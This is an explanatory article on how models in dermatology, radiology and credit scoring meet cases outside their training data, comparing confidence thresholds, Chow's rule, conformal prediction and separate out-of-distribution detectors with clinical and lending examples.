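# Recognizing cases outside a model's competence in dermatology, radiology and credit scoring

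## What it means for a case to fall outside a model's competence

Hospitals and lenders use statistical models to help judge credit applications, X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Developers fit such a model to past cases with known outcomes, and it can then compute an answer for almost any new case, even one unlike all the past cases. A chest model trained on adults can process a toddler's X-ray, and a scorecard fitted on approved borrowers can score an applicant the lender would always have refused. Dermatologists, radiologists and lenders all have to recognize such cases and decide what to do with them, though the problem differs between fields.

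### How the three systems produce an answer

A skin-lesion classifier takes a photograph and returns a probability for each condition on a list its developers fixed before training. A neural network computes a raw score for each condition, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With K conditions and scores f₁ to f_K, the probability of condition k is exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)). The user typically sees the condition with the highest probability, or the top few.

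Radiology software often takes films straight from the hospital's picture archive, without anyone choosing them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a typical case in its 2024 clearance of SmartChest, a program from the company Milvue. SmartChest receives chest films automatically and checks them for fluid around the lung and for air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It then flags suspicious films on the radiologist's worklist so that they can move up the queue. Milvue trained it on 9,560 images from four French institutions.

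Routing rules determine which program receives each scan, mostly by matching text labels attached to the scan. In the hospital system that *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* (2023) describes, an X-ray with the study description "PELVIS" went to a hip-fracture model. Such labels are often missing. In *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026) found that the label recording the use of contrast dye was missing from 43% of the CT series in one dataset and 93% in another.

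A credit score starts from a credit bureau's file on a consumer. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) lists the usual inputs as payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length of the credit history, the mix of accounts and recent applications. Logistic regression or a machine-learning method combines them to rank people by their likelihood of default. The two best-known American scores range from 300 to 850. The lender then compares the score with its cutoffs. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and looks further into the applications in between.

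### Training support and distribution shift

A model's training support is the range of cases represented in the data it learned from. A case is out-of-distribution when it falls outside that range, for example because it involves a disease, scanner or type of applicant absent from the data.

In practice, the boundary of a model's competence is often unclear. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that changes to an image range from harmless blemishes to artefacts that destroy the information the model needs, with no agreed line between them. A type of case can also be present in the training data but very rare. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* (2022) studied a chest X-ray model in use at a Vietnamese hospital, where many of the abnormal films it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones. Only 0.46%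 of the training images had that label.

Distribution shift is a change between the population a model was trained on and the one it is used on. The term describes a population, whereas "out-of-distribution" describes a single case, so a shift can occur even when every case is within the range of the training data. At the Vietnamese hospital, 27.9% of films were abnormal, against 48.4% in the training data. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of abnormal films it catches, fell from 0.831 to 0.653. The lower proportion of abnormal films is one possible cause; the study also names differences in scanners and the extra clinical information that the hospital's radiologists had. In dermatology, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2025) found that acne, eczema and psoriasis were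 much more common in a model's development data than among patients at Stanford, where skin infections were more frequent.

Researchers usually separate two types of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs X change but the relation between an input and the right answer Y stays the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) writes this as P_s(X) ≠ P_t(X) with P_s(Y|X) = P_t(Y|X), where s is the training setting and t is the setting of use. It lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations as common causes. In the other type, which the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls concept or semantic shift, the inputs include classes absent from the training data.

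### A missing disease, a misdirected scan, a refused applicant

In dermatology, the typical case outside a classifier's competence is a rare condition that is not on its list of possible diagnoses, so any diagnosis it gives is wrong. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) mentions a study in which hundreds of these conditions together made up around 20% of cases.

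In radiology, a case can fall outside a model's competence because the image is of the wrong kind, even though a right answer may well exist. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) lists archive errors that send scans of other body parts to lung software among the common failures in deployment. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan ran a lung-tumour model on scans from outside its training data, including abdominal scans of patients with kidney cancer and of people with a healthy pancreas. Across all the outside datasets, the model marked at least one supposed tumour on almost 90% of scans.

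Children's scans are a subtler case, because a child's chest film looks much like an adult's. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of adult-trained tools used on children without adaptation, and 18 of them reported worse performance. The software found 68–100% of lung nodules in adults but 26–68% in children. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* (2022) tested adult chest software on 2,273 children's films and measured a sensitivity of 67.2%, which rose to 86.4% when the analysis excluded enlarged hearts and children aged two or younger. A teenager's chest is probably similar enough to an adult's for the software to work, but the study made both exclusions together, so the gain can't be attributed to age alone.

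Credit scoring has a different gap, because a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "selective labels" for outcomes known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Its example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant.

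Lending data can lack repayment outcomes for a large share of applicants. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 applications made to the online lender LendingClub in 2012. In 180,903 of them, or 46%, the recorded credit score was below the lender's minimum of 660, and none of those led to a loan. A model fitted to LendingClub's repayment records therefore has no examples from that score range.

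A model still produces scores for cases outside its competence. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, fitted a scorecard to approved borrowers and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk and none low risk. The study took this as a sign that the lender had good grounds for its rejections, but nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. Because the scorecard was fitted only to people the lender chose to approve, its agreement with the lender is weak evidence that either was right.

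Selective labels also cause trouble for kinds of applicants the lender sometimes approves. Suppose two applicants have identical files and a loan officer refuses one after an interview. The refused applicant is inside the training support, but the interview may have revealed something relevant to repayment. Mansouri assumes a limit, written Γ, on how far the odds of default among refused applicants can differ from the odds among approved applicants with the same file. If half of the approved applicants default and Γ is 2, the default rate among the refused can lie anywhere from one third to two thirds. The lender's records cannot narrow that range, and the value of Γ has to come from outside them.

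Statisticians can fill such gaps with a "shadow variable", which predicts the outcome but has no influence of its own on whose outcome gets recorded. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, looked for one in two credit-scoring applications and found none that was usable. This problem is general, because a lender trying to predict repayment will use whatever characteristics predict it, and any characteristic the lender uses affects who gets approved.

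Errors are also more likely to be discovered in dermatology and radiology than in credit scoring. A biopsy can show that a skin classifier was wrong, and a radiologist still reads every film that SmartChest has processed. But a lender's own records never show that it wrongly refused a borrower.

### Why the model answers anyway

A classifier can favor a listed condition even when the patient has none of them, partly because its softmax probabilities must sum to one. If a classifier lists three conditions and computes raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose a photograph shows a fourth disease, and the scores drop to −8, −9 and −10 because the network detects little sign of any listed condition. The probabilities are the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Unless the developers add an entry for "none of these", all the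 probability is assigned to diseases the patient does not have.

The other part is extrapolation. Take a lender that predicts repayment from one input, the length of the credit history, and fits a logistic regression on files between 12 and 120 months long:

log-odds of repayment = −2 + 0.05 × months of history

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment. At 12 months of history the formula gives log-odds of −1.4, or a probability of 0.20. The probability rises to 0.50 at 40 months and 0.98 at 120 months. At 300 months the log-odds are 13 and the probability is above 0.99999, or about two defaults in a million loans. Files that stop at ten years can't support that figure. The true curve might flatten after 120 months, or turn down if people with very long histories tend to be retired and living on less. The formula extends the line anyway, so an applicant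 with 300 months of history clears any cutoff the lender is likely to set.

Neural networks can also give high-confidence predictions for inputs far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network is built from units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every class's raw score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The theorem states that, for almost any input x, multiplying x by a growing number α makes the softmax probability of one class tend to 1. It requires that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

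The proof uses the same mechanism as the credit example. Far enough from the origin, the path through x stays in one region, where the scores are straight lines with different slopes. The gap between the highest score and the rest therefore grows without limit, and the softmax gives the highest-scoring class a probability close to 1. A rule that rejects low-confidence answers will therefore miss these inputs.

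The theorem's relevance in practice depends on the data. Pixel values are bounded, so a photograph can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Incomes and months of history have no such built-in limit, so a ReLU network given credit data comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Many machine-learning credit models consist of decision trees, whose errors are less obvious. A tree's output stays flat past the last split in the data, so the applicant with 300 months of history gets the same output as at 120. Hein and colleagues also show that confidence does not have to grow far from the data, because radial basis function networks, whose scores fade with distance from the training examples, give each of K classes a probability close to 1/K there.

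### Hard cases and unfamiliar cases

Suppose a classifier puts the chance that a mole is a melanoma at 50%. If the training data held thousands of moles that looked like this one, and half were melanomas, then 50% is the correct answer. More photographs of the same kind will not improve it, because the picture does not contain enough information to tell whether the mole is a melanoma. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the training data held no moles of this sort, the classifier might as easily have returned 3% or 99%, since the figure depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate. This is epistemic uncertainty, which the right data would remove.

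A single probability does not distinguish a borderline case from one outside the model's competence. FinRegLab's lender, who reviews scores between 600 and 700 more closely, will catch applicants whose risk is middling based on many similar files, but will pass the applicant with 300 months of history without that review.

More data can fill a gap in a model's knowledge only if the data come from the kind of cases the model lacks. Mansouri shows this with simulated populations, computing a guaranteed range for a model's average loss on its worst quarter of cases. Raising the number of records from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the average width of the range from 0.614 to 0.147. About 0.095 of that width came from outcomes that the selection process hid, and more records from the same process would not have reduced it. Similarly, a lender that collects repayment records only from approved borrowers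 does not observe how rejected applicants would have repaid.

### Who or what should draw the limit

Instead of answering, a system can abstain or defer. Abstention means that the model gives no answer on a case, as when SmartChest receives a side view or an image of a patient of an excluded age and returns "NOT PROCESSED". Deferral means that the case passes from the model to a person for a decision. A model can abstain without deferring. For example, a consumer whose file does not meet a score's minimum scoring criteria gets no score, and the lender may then reject the application without anyone reading the file.

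Developers, researchers and regulators have taken five broad approaches to setting the limit. One lets the model answer only when its confidence score clears a threshold. Another adds a separate detector that measures how much each input differs from the training data, regardless of what the model predicts. A more traditional approach has people specify in advance which patients, images or credit files the model may handle. Some researchers would instead send each case to either the model or a human expert, whichever is more likely to be right, so that the expert's mistakes count as well as the model's. Others would extend the model's competence by gathering data on diseases, children and refused applicants missing from the training data, so that fewer cases fall outside it.

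## The view that a model's own confidence should decide when it answers

Selective prediction requires less from a hospital or lender than the other four approaches. A classifier already produces a confidence score with each answer, and under selective prediction it gives the answer only when that score is above a threshold. Developers don't have to guess which rare diseases or misdirected scans will appear, and they can add the threshold to a finished model without retraining it.

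*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* argues for this view in medicine. When it appeared, the FDA had approved only a few machine-learning devices for use without supervision, all in low-risk settings, and clinicians had to oversee every use of the others. The paper proposes instead that the model give guidance on easy cases and a clinician take the difficult ones. If most cases are easy, this could save clinicians a lot of time at little risk. The argument depends on the confidence score separating the easy cases from the difficult ones.

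### Chow's rule

In papers published in 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out where to set the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and a referral has a loss of d, the same for every case. Let p be the true probability of the most likely diagnosis. Giving that diagnosis has an expected loss of 1 − p, and giving any other has an expected loss at least as high. Answering is therefore better than referring when 1 − p < d, or p > 1 − d, and the two are equally good when p = 1 − d. Because this rule minimizes the expected loss for each case, it also minimizes the average loss.

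With d = 0.2, for example, the model answers when its top probability is at least 0.8. Most researchers assume that d is below 0.5, because with a higher value the model would give some answers that are more likely wrong than right.

The same reasoning applies when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the loss is 20 for missing a cancer, 1 for recalling a healthy woman and 0.2 for referring a scan to a radiologist. If the probability of cancer is p, clearing the scan has an average loss of 20p, so it beats referral only when p is below 0.01. Recalling the woman has an average loss of 1 − p, so it beats referral only when p is above 0.8. Scans with p between 0.01 and 0.8 go to the radiologist.

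*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) also showed that the error rate can be computed from the rate of referrals at different thresholds. A hospital with correct probabilities could therefore work out its error rate without checking any diagnoses. In practice the probabilities are estimates, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and referrals when these estimates are inaccurate. It proposes using a separate threshold for each class.

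Small errors in the probabilities may not matter much, though. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that Chow's rule depends only on which answer is most probable and whether its probability exceeds 1 − d. If the threshold is 0.8, a model that reports 0.96 when the true probability is 0.88 makes the same decision as a perfect one. A disease that isn't on the model's list is a more serious problem. The true probability of every listed diagnosis is then zero, so the model should refer the case whatever its softmax probabilities.

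### Coverage and selective risk

Few hospitals could put a number on d. An alternative is to choose a tolerable error rate and see how many cases the model can answer within it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define the two quantities involved. Let f be the classifier, and let g(x) be 1 if the system answers case x and 0 if it does not. Let ℓ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then:

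coverage: φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ

Coverage is the number of cases answered divided by the total, and selective risk is the number of wrong answers divided by the number answered. Each confidence threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score is useful, selective risk falls as the threshold rises and coverage shrinks. If the score is unrelated to whether answers are right, the curve is flat, and referring more cases adds work without reducing selective risk.

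Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers, using the top softmax probability as the score. The score only had to rank cases, not be accurate as a probability. Their method takes labelled images that the model was not trained on, tries a threshold and counts the errors among the images that score above it. It then computes the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. For instance, if a model makes no errors in 300 answers, that limit is about 1% at 95% confidence, because a model with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. The method searches for the threshold that keeps the limit just under the target error rate.

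On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the model answered almost 60% of the images, and Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label was among its top five guesses for 98% of those.

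Ranking by uncertainty can also remain useful under some distribution shift. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) trained a network to trace blood vessels in retinal photographs. Deferring the least certain 25% of pixels removed about 80% of the errors. On two datasets from elsewhere, the network's overlap with the correct tracing fell by 6.5 points, but its uncertainty still ranked a wrong pixel above a right one more than 83% of the time. This is encouraging for hospitals with different cameras, but every image still showed a retina with vessels, so the experiment did not test an unseen disease.

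El-Yaniv and Wiener also have a result that counts against confidence thresholds. They assume noise-free data, where some rule in the model family labels every case correctly. The best strategy that guarantees no errors is then to consider every rule that fits the training data and answer only where all of them agree. This differs from a threshold on one model's score, since two rules that fit the data can give confident but contradictory answers on a new case. Such disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar case. However, for linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a population in which any method that guarantees zero errors has to refer every case.

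### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of diagnoses instead of one, and makes the set large enough to contain the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The developers set aside n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training. For each case they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right diagnosis. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 calibration cases, this is the 90th score. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15.

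The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a bad model will produce sets too large to be useful.

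A clinic could let the system answer when the set contains one diagnosis and refer the patient otherwise. But the 90% is an average over all patients and does not apply to the single-diagnosis answers alone, which could contain most of the errors. *Learn then Test* (2021) avoids this problem by calibrating the threshold directly against the error rate among answered cases. In a test on ImageNet it aimed for a selective risk of at most 15%, with no more than a 10% chance of exceeding it. (Papers on conformal prediction often use "coverage" for how often the set contains the right answer, which is different from the share of cases answered.)

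All of these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. A set drawn from the model's list of diagnoses can never include a disease that isn't on the list. If 50 of 1,050 patients have such a disease and the sets include the correct diagnosis for 90% of the others, they include it for only about 86% of patients overall.

### Fifty cases of an unseen condition

A skin classifier might see 1,000 cases of conditions it was trained on, answer 700 of them and get 21 wrong. Then 50 patients arrive with a condition that was absent from its training data. If the classifier is confident enough to answer 40 of these cases, all 40 answers will be wrong, because the correct diagnosis is not one it can give.

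| Cases | Number | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1,000 | 700 | 21 | 70% | 3% |
| Unseen condition | 50 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 100% |
| All | 1,050 | 740 | 61 | 70.5% | 8.2% |

Selective risk almost triples while coverage hardly changes, so a clinic that monitors only its referral rate would not notice the increase in risk. Changing the threshold helps only if the unseen cases score lower than the familiar ones. If the classifier had been confident about only 5 of the 50, selective risk would have been 3.7%. The argument for selective prediction is therefore much stronger for hard cases than for unfamiliar ones, on which networks tend to be overconfident.

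### Mammograms that the software reads alone

The best clinical evidence for selective prediction comes from breast screening in the Netherlands, where two radiologists read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues tested a strategy in which software reads alone when it is certain. They ran a model on 41,469 past exams of 15,522 women, taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* identifies the model's supplier as ScreenPoint Medical.

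*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the design. For each exam, the model gave a probability of malignancy and an estimate of its own uncertainty. Verboom's team compared several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the average malignancy score in the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when a probability is near one half and falls to zero as it approaches 0 or 1. If the model's uncertainty was low, its output alone determined whether the woman was recalled; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The team set the thresholds on half of the women and tested the strategy on the other half.

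The software read 38% of the exams alone. The strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, against 6.7 with standard double reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, against 23.9. The uncertainty estimate separated more reliable readings from less reliable ones. The model's area under the curve, the chance that it scores a random exam with cancer above a random exam without, was 0.96 for readings classed as certain and 0.87 for those classed as uncertain. Cancer was about as common in both groups, at 9.8 and 8.6 per 1,000, so the certain group did not just consist of the women least likely to have it.

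In the test half, the strategy would have missed one cancer that the screening program found, on a mammogram the software had classified as normal with high confidence. It was an early, non-invasive cancer in a 52-year-old woman. The first radiologist also judged the mammogram normal, and the program recalled her only after the second radiologist disagreed and the case went to arbitration.

These results are strong, but they are weak evidence of how the strategy would perform on unfamiliar cases. Verboom's team calibrated and tested it on women from the same screening program over the same years, so the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases was close to true by design. The study was also retrospective, and Verboom wants a prospective trial to measure how much reading time the strategy would save. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would probably differ in countries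 such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each exam.

A commercial product now takes a similar approach. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. In addition to confidence in individual cases, Vara describes a separate monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the large German study behind the product tested radiologists reading with AI support, not the software reading alone.

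### Chest X-rays that the software reports as normal

Some chest X-ray software uses a narrower form of selective prediction, in which it can only report films as "normal" by itself and sends all others to a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) identifies ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, as the first such product with a European CE mark for autonomous reporting.

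An early study of ChestLink in the Copenhagen region covered 1,529 patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* reports that the software recognized 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal films. It also cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 7.8% of all exams, according to AuntMinnie. The 99.1% sensitivity implies that it also cleared about 10 abnormal films. Although these are only 0.9% of the abnormal films, they are nearly 8% of the roughly 130 films cleared, which is the selective risk.

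In 2024 Louis Plesner of Herlev and Gentofte Hospital and colleagues tried several thresholds for a commercial tool on films from 1,961 adults at four Danish hospitals. Radiologists judged 1,231 of the films abnormal and 730 normal. Gotkine (2024), in *AI Off-Label Tool Can Correctly Exclude Pathology in Chest Radiographs*, gives the share of abnormal films caught and the share of normal films cleared at each threshold. Together with the totals, these give three points on a risk-coverage curve, where coverage means the share of all films that the tool would have reported as normal:

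| Abnormal films caught | Normal films cleared | Coverage (approx.) | Selective risk (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | 3% |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | 6% |

Moving from the first threshold to the second doubles coverage and raises selective risk about sixfold. The last step adds little coverage but nearly doubles the risk.

The errors also differed in severity. When Plesner's team set the tool to catch the same share of abnormal films as the original radiology reports (87.2%), it made critical misses in 2.2% of abnormal films, compared with 1.1% for the reports. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, Plesner suggests that radiologists make less serious mistakes because they consider the patient's clinical situation when they interpret a film. The software therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be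 as safe. Its rate of critical misses fell to the radiologists' level once it caught at least 95.4% of abnormal films.

The largest recent test is *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a silent trial in which the software ran on real patients' films but did not affect their care. Over 12 months, Annalise CXR Enterprise processed 63,083 adult films from five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service and classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Radiologists' reports matched that classification for about 94% of these. After excluding 412 cases in which language software had misclassified the radiologist's report, experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses.

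Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 divided by all 63,083 films. Selective risk covers only the films the software would have reported alone, so it is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%. That is still low, and it comes from a year of ordinary hospital work rather than a curated dataset. Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures, so they look more like hard cases than unfamiliar ones.

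Restricting the software to "normal" protects against some unfamiliar cases. If a strange disease makes a film look odd, the software will probably send it to a radiologist. But software that has never learned the signs of a disease may call the film normal. The Vietnamese hospital's model may have failed in this way when it missed many broken ribs and collarbones, having seen very few in training. Raising the threshold does not always help. One of the Danish patients had a faint rib fracture that the tool missed at all three thresholds, though the radiology report did not mention it either.

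The savings are also smaller than Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, suggests. Oxipit puts them at 15% to 40% of daily reporting, while *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found a potential reduction of 15% and cites earlier estimates of 8% to 17%. The savings depend on how many films are normal, which varies a lot between clinics and hospitals. Oxipit begins each installation by running ChestLink on the customer's past films and reports, which is sensible because it checks the software on the hospital's own patients and scanners.

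That check becomes outdated as patients and equipment change. Hospitals normally find errors by comparing readings, but Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible if no radiologist reads the cleared films. They suggest having radiologists report a random sample of them. Without such a sample, a hospital would have to rely on reports of harm, and staff rarely report problems with medical devices.

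### The lender's review band

FinRegLab's example lender, who reviews applicants scoring between 600 and 700, seems to do the same. Chow's rule also gives two cutoffs with a band for referral between them when one kind of error is worse than the other, as in the cancer example. Referral makes sense for borderline applicants because a payslip or bank statement may settle whether a loan is worth making.

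But the band marks medium risk, and an unfamiliar applicant can get any score. Such an applicant gets a review at 650 only because the score happened to fall in the band. The lender would have automatically approved the same applicant at 720 and refused them at 580.

Credit scores also fit Chow's rule poorly because they mainly rank people. FinRegLab explains that the likelihood of default at a given score changes with the economy. A cutoff of 700 can mean a much higher default rate in a recession than in a good year, so a lender would have to keep moving its cutoffs to apply the same rule. Lenders can also respond to risk by charging a higher interest rate instead of referring the case. In FinRegLab's example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6% and one with 660 pays 6.7%. The extra interest covers expected losses on a known group of borrowers, but nobody can work out the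 right premium for an applicant unlike any of them.

Finally, a lender can measure only part of its selective risk. Suppose it has 1,000 applicants, approves 500, declines 200 and reviews 300, so its coverage is 70%. If 15 of the 500 default, the error rate among approvals is 3%. The lender's other errors are refusals of people who would have repaid, which could number from 0 to 200. Its selective risk is therefore between 2% and 31%. Conformal prediction can't narrow this range, because the calibration cases need known outcomes and the lender has those only for people it approved.

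## The view that a separate detector should screen each case

A classifier's confidence measures only how likely each answer on its list is relative to the others. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a model trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of the two.

Supporters of a separate detector therefore also want to measure how well the input fits the training data as a whole. A clinic can use a confidence threshold to refer moles that could be benign or malignant, and add the detector to screen out images of diseases that aren't among the model's possible diagnoses.

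### Scores for unfamiliarity

Researchers usually compare detectors with a baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max_k p(k|x)

A low value counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Selective prediction uses the same number. In the earlier example, it was 0.67 for both photographs, although the raw scores were 2, 1 and 0 for the familiar disease and −8, −9 and −10 for the unfamiliar one.

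The energy score keeps the information that the softmax discards:

E(x) = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The familiar photograph has an energy of −2.4 and the unfamiliar one 7.6, so a threshold between them would reject the second. This works only if unfamiliar inputs lower the raw scores. A ReLU network's raw scores can instead grow on inputs far from its training data, and the energy score then makes those inputs look very familiar.

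Another approach looks at an earlier stage of the network. Before it computes the raw scores, the network condenses the image into a list of numbers called features, written e(x). Developers calculate the average features μ_k of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is then the unfamiliarity score (usually left squared):

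d(x) = min_k (e(x) − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_k)

The matrix scales each deviation relative to how much the feature usually varies. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the others, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score. If its standard deviation is 10, the same deviation adds only 0.09.

None of these scores requires examples of unfamiliar cases. Outlier exposure does, because it trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of known outliers. The training loss has two parts:

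L = (average loss on familiar cases) + α × (average loss on outliers)

For an outlier, the target is a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes, and α sets how much weight this target gets in training. Developers can instead add a "none of these" class, often called a reject bucket, and train the model to assign outliers to it.

Most studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that the detector scores a random unfamiliar case as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A detector that guessed would have an AUROC of about 50%.

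### Google's detector for rare skin conditions

Dermatology suits outlier exposure because many rare conditions are well known, and a large collection of photographs will contain a few cases of each. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. An earlier Google system could distinguish 26 common conditions, which made up about 80% of cases. The rest belonged to 199 rarer conditions, each with fewer than 100 cases and some with only one.

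To test the detector on conditions it had never seen, the team divided the rare conditions into separate groups: 68 for training, 66 for tuning and 65 for the final test. Some of the rare conditions used in training would also appear in a clinic, so the test may understate how well the detector would do there.

A reject bucket puts hair loss, nail disorders and unusual rashes into one class, although they have little in common. Roy and colleagues instead gave each of the 68 rare training conditions its own abstention class. The network therefore has 94 outputs, and its softmax probabilities sum to one across all of them. They called the method hierarchical outlier detection, because training rewards the network at two levels:

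1. The fine loss is −log p(y|x), where y is the exact condition. It is small when the network gives that condition a high probability.
2. The network adds up the probabilities of the 68 rare conditions to get p(out|x). The other 26 sum to p(in|x).
3. The coarse loss is −log p(out|x) for a rare condition and −log p(in|x) for a common one. It ignores which condition within the group is right.
4. Training minimizes L = L_fine + λ × L_coarse, with λ = 0.1.
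5. In use, p(out|x) is the unfamiliarity score, and the system abstains when it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a patient has a condition that was absent from training. The network might assign 25% to eczema, 1% to each of sixty rare conditions, and the remaining 15% to the other common conditions. Eczema is the most probable single diagnosis, but p(out|x) is 60%, the sum of the rare conditions' probabilities. Each rare label is wrong for this patient, but the system uses only the sum.

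The main results were:

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| Maximum softmax | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| Reject bucket | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| 68 abstention classes, fine loss only | 78.3% | 75.6% |
| Hierarchical outlier detection | 79.4% | 74.0% |
| Best ensemble of five models | 83.0% | 76.3% |

Most of the improvement over the reject bucket came from splitting the bucket up. The coarse loss added about a point, but weighting it too heavily reduced accuracy on the common conditions, which fell to 50.5% with λ = 1. Guha Roy and Ren also report that sorting cases into common and rare before naming the condition worked less well than doing both at once.

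Detection also improved with a wider variety of rare conditions in training. With 17 conditions, the AUROC was 73.1%, barely above the baseline that used none. It rose to 77.4% with 34 and rose further with 68. A hospital with photographs of only a handful of rare diseases can therefore expect little benefit from the method.

Even the best ensemble, which combined models pretrained on everyday photographs with models pretrained on unlabelled skin images, left a lot of overlap between common and rare conditions. When the threshold was set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 61.4% of the other. Performance was better for the most dangerous rare conditions, at 89.2%, though the test included only 64 such cases. The 94.3% for patients with the darkest skin is very weak evidence because it is based on 46 cases.

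Roy and colleagues also assigned a penalty of 1 to a wrong diagnosis and 0.5 to abstaining on a common condition. The total penalty was lowest when the ensemble caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare conditions made up 44% of the test set, about twice their share in the original data. A clinic that used the same penalties but saw a smaller share of rare conditions would want a less cautious threshold, because abstaining would be worthwhile less often.

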